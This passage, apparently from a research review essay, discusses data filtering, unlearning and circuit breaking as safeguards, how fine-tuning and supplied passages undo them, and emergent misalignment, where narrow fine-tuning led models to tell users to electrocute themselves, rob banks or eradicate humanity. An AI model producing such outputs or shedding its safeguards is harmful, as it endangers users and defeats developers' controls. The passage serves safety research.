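The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They used about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than an unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Some of these safeguards failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but filtering remained effective.

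O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to this protection. The retraining used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined group could do more of it. They think good data might be the greater obstacle, since the harmless research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions about the missing subject when given a relevant passage, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

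Filtering also seems to work for only some kinds of ability. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can develop without specific sources.

If they are right, filtering is better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control. A developer can identify most documents about engineering viruses, but planning and persuasion are harder to filter out because they appear in novels, business advice and ordinary conversation. A model that knows no virology is also still general-purpose if it can do everything else.

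### Removing abilities afterwards

Unlearning methods are meant to suppress an ability a model already has. Circuit breaking, one of the best known, trains the model so that dangerous material no longer produces its usual pattern of internal activity, while harmless material still does. Because dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, unlearning usually impairs some legitimate uses as well.

The main weakness is that the ability often comes back, as it did when researchers retrained models that had these safeguards. A likely reason is that the training used to add the safeguards changes how a model uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself.

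Unlearning is still useful alongside filtering. Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using dangerous passages that someone supplied, which filtering alone couldn't do. The combination may be quite strong for a company that keeps a model on its own computers, where outsiders can't retrain it. If anyone can download the model, the removal of abilities has to withstand much harsher attacks, including retraining.

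### When narrow training has broad effects

Companies often adapt a general-purpose model to one job by fine-tuning it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a case where fine-tuning a model for a narrow task also substantially changed its behavior outside that task.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

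Fine-tuning on secure code, one of two control conditions, had no such effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports no effect either in the other control, which used the same insecure code with user requests that said it was for teaching or research. Only the code's apparent purpose differed in that control, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce the effect, and subtly wrong advice produced a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. A company could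 easily have subtly wrong answers in its training data without noticing.

How often it happens depends heavily on the model, the data and the questions:

- In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong car, career or education advice. Before that training, more than 95% of its answers were aligned.
- In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation. Only one of six models then showed a significant effect, with 18% of its answers misaligned.
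- Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The insecure-code dataset produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions most earlier studies had used, although it did make the models more discriminatory.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and calculated how far fine-tuning had moved each model towards the worst possible result:

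shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be the increase divided by the largest possible increase, or 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and larger models were not consistently safer. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift. The two extremes call for some caution because Ministral also lost general competence, and the fine-tuning method may have reached less of Qwen's unusual internal structure.

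Researchers disagree about the cause. According to Wang and colleagues, bad examples strengthen a "toxic persona" that the model picked up from its original training text. They found a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent this persona. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns to web text about villains and domination.

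Giordani argues instead that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training, so the model returns to its earlier behavior. In one example, a model trained on insecure code and a version that had never had safety training assigned similar probabilities to a harmful sentence. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o without training to refuse harmful requests. It scored only 7% for misalignment at first and much higher after training on bad advice, a rise that lost safety training can't easily explain.

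Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a plainer account. They measured how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Questions closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The form of the data also mattered, as examples written as code produced on average about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts how it will answer afterwards.

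This last account seems the most useful to a product developer, whatever the underlying mechanism, because it implies that the side effects of narrow training are uneven and that the developer can estimate in advance where they will be worst.

Repairing the damage may be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery, but most of the recovery disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked fine on the standard questions but misbehaved again when a coding-related instruction came first. They did so more often if the mixture had contained more insecure code. A company that sold such a model as a coding assistant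 would be using it in the setting where the problem returned.

Fine-tuning a general model for one job leaves most of its other abilities in place and can change how it uses them, so a developer needs to test the model outside that job too. This is much less of a concern for Transpara or Mini-Enedina, which can't converse about other subjects.

### What narrowness costs in performance

Michaud and colleagues write that the most competent AI systems in any domain are now general ones. They didn't measure this, and the comparisons in earlier sections show more mixed results.

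General models did much better than narrow ones on the protein-design benchmark and in Toropov's robot tests. A developer who insisted on a narrow system would apparently lose a good deal of performance in both cases.

The mammography results support the opposite conclusion, since the network that detected cancer best on unfamiliar images was built specifically for mammograms. The adapted DINOv2 is an intermediate case, because broad training on photographs made it more accurate but its abilities stayed narrow.

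None of these comparisons used the same data and computing power for both sides. General models have received far more investment, which may explain some of their lead.

Based on this evidence, I think narrowness is a small disadvantage when a task has one kind of input and plenty of reliable examples, and a larger one when the task draws on general knowledge. Much of the work that people now give to AI agents, such as writing software, draws on general knowledge.

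### What would show that strong narrow systems are practical

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes general models capable. If a model's intelligence is mostly a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract the few they need. But a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to build if that intelligence comes from a single method of reasoning that serves every task.

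A convincing experiment would take a job that currently seems to need a general model, such as maintaining a company's software. Developers would build a specialised system for that job and compare its quality and cost with those of the best general model on new, real work. If the specialised system came within a few percentage points of the general model, it would be good enough for many buyers.

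Independent testers would then look for the abilities the system was supposed to lack, such as persuading people or planning a long project outside software. They would test it in its normal coding setting and on general questions, give it helpful documents, and try to retrain it. The best measure would be how much computing the retraining takes. Suppose a comparable model that never had the skill of persuasion needs 1,000 hours of computing to learn it. If the specialised system learns it in 20 hours, the ability was probably still there in some form. If the system also needs about 1,000 hours, that is good evidence that the ability was missing.

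Nobody has yet reported a result like this for a job of that difficulty. If the specialised system became competitive only after its developers had put back most of what a general model knows, that failure would show that, for that job at least, people have to choose between a weaker system and one whose safety depends on something other than missing abilities.
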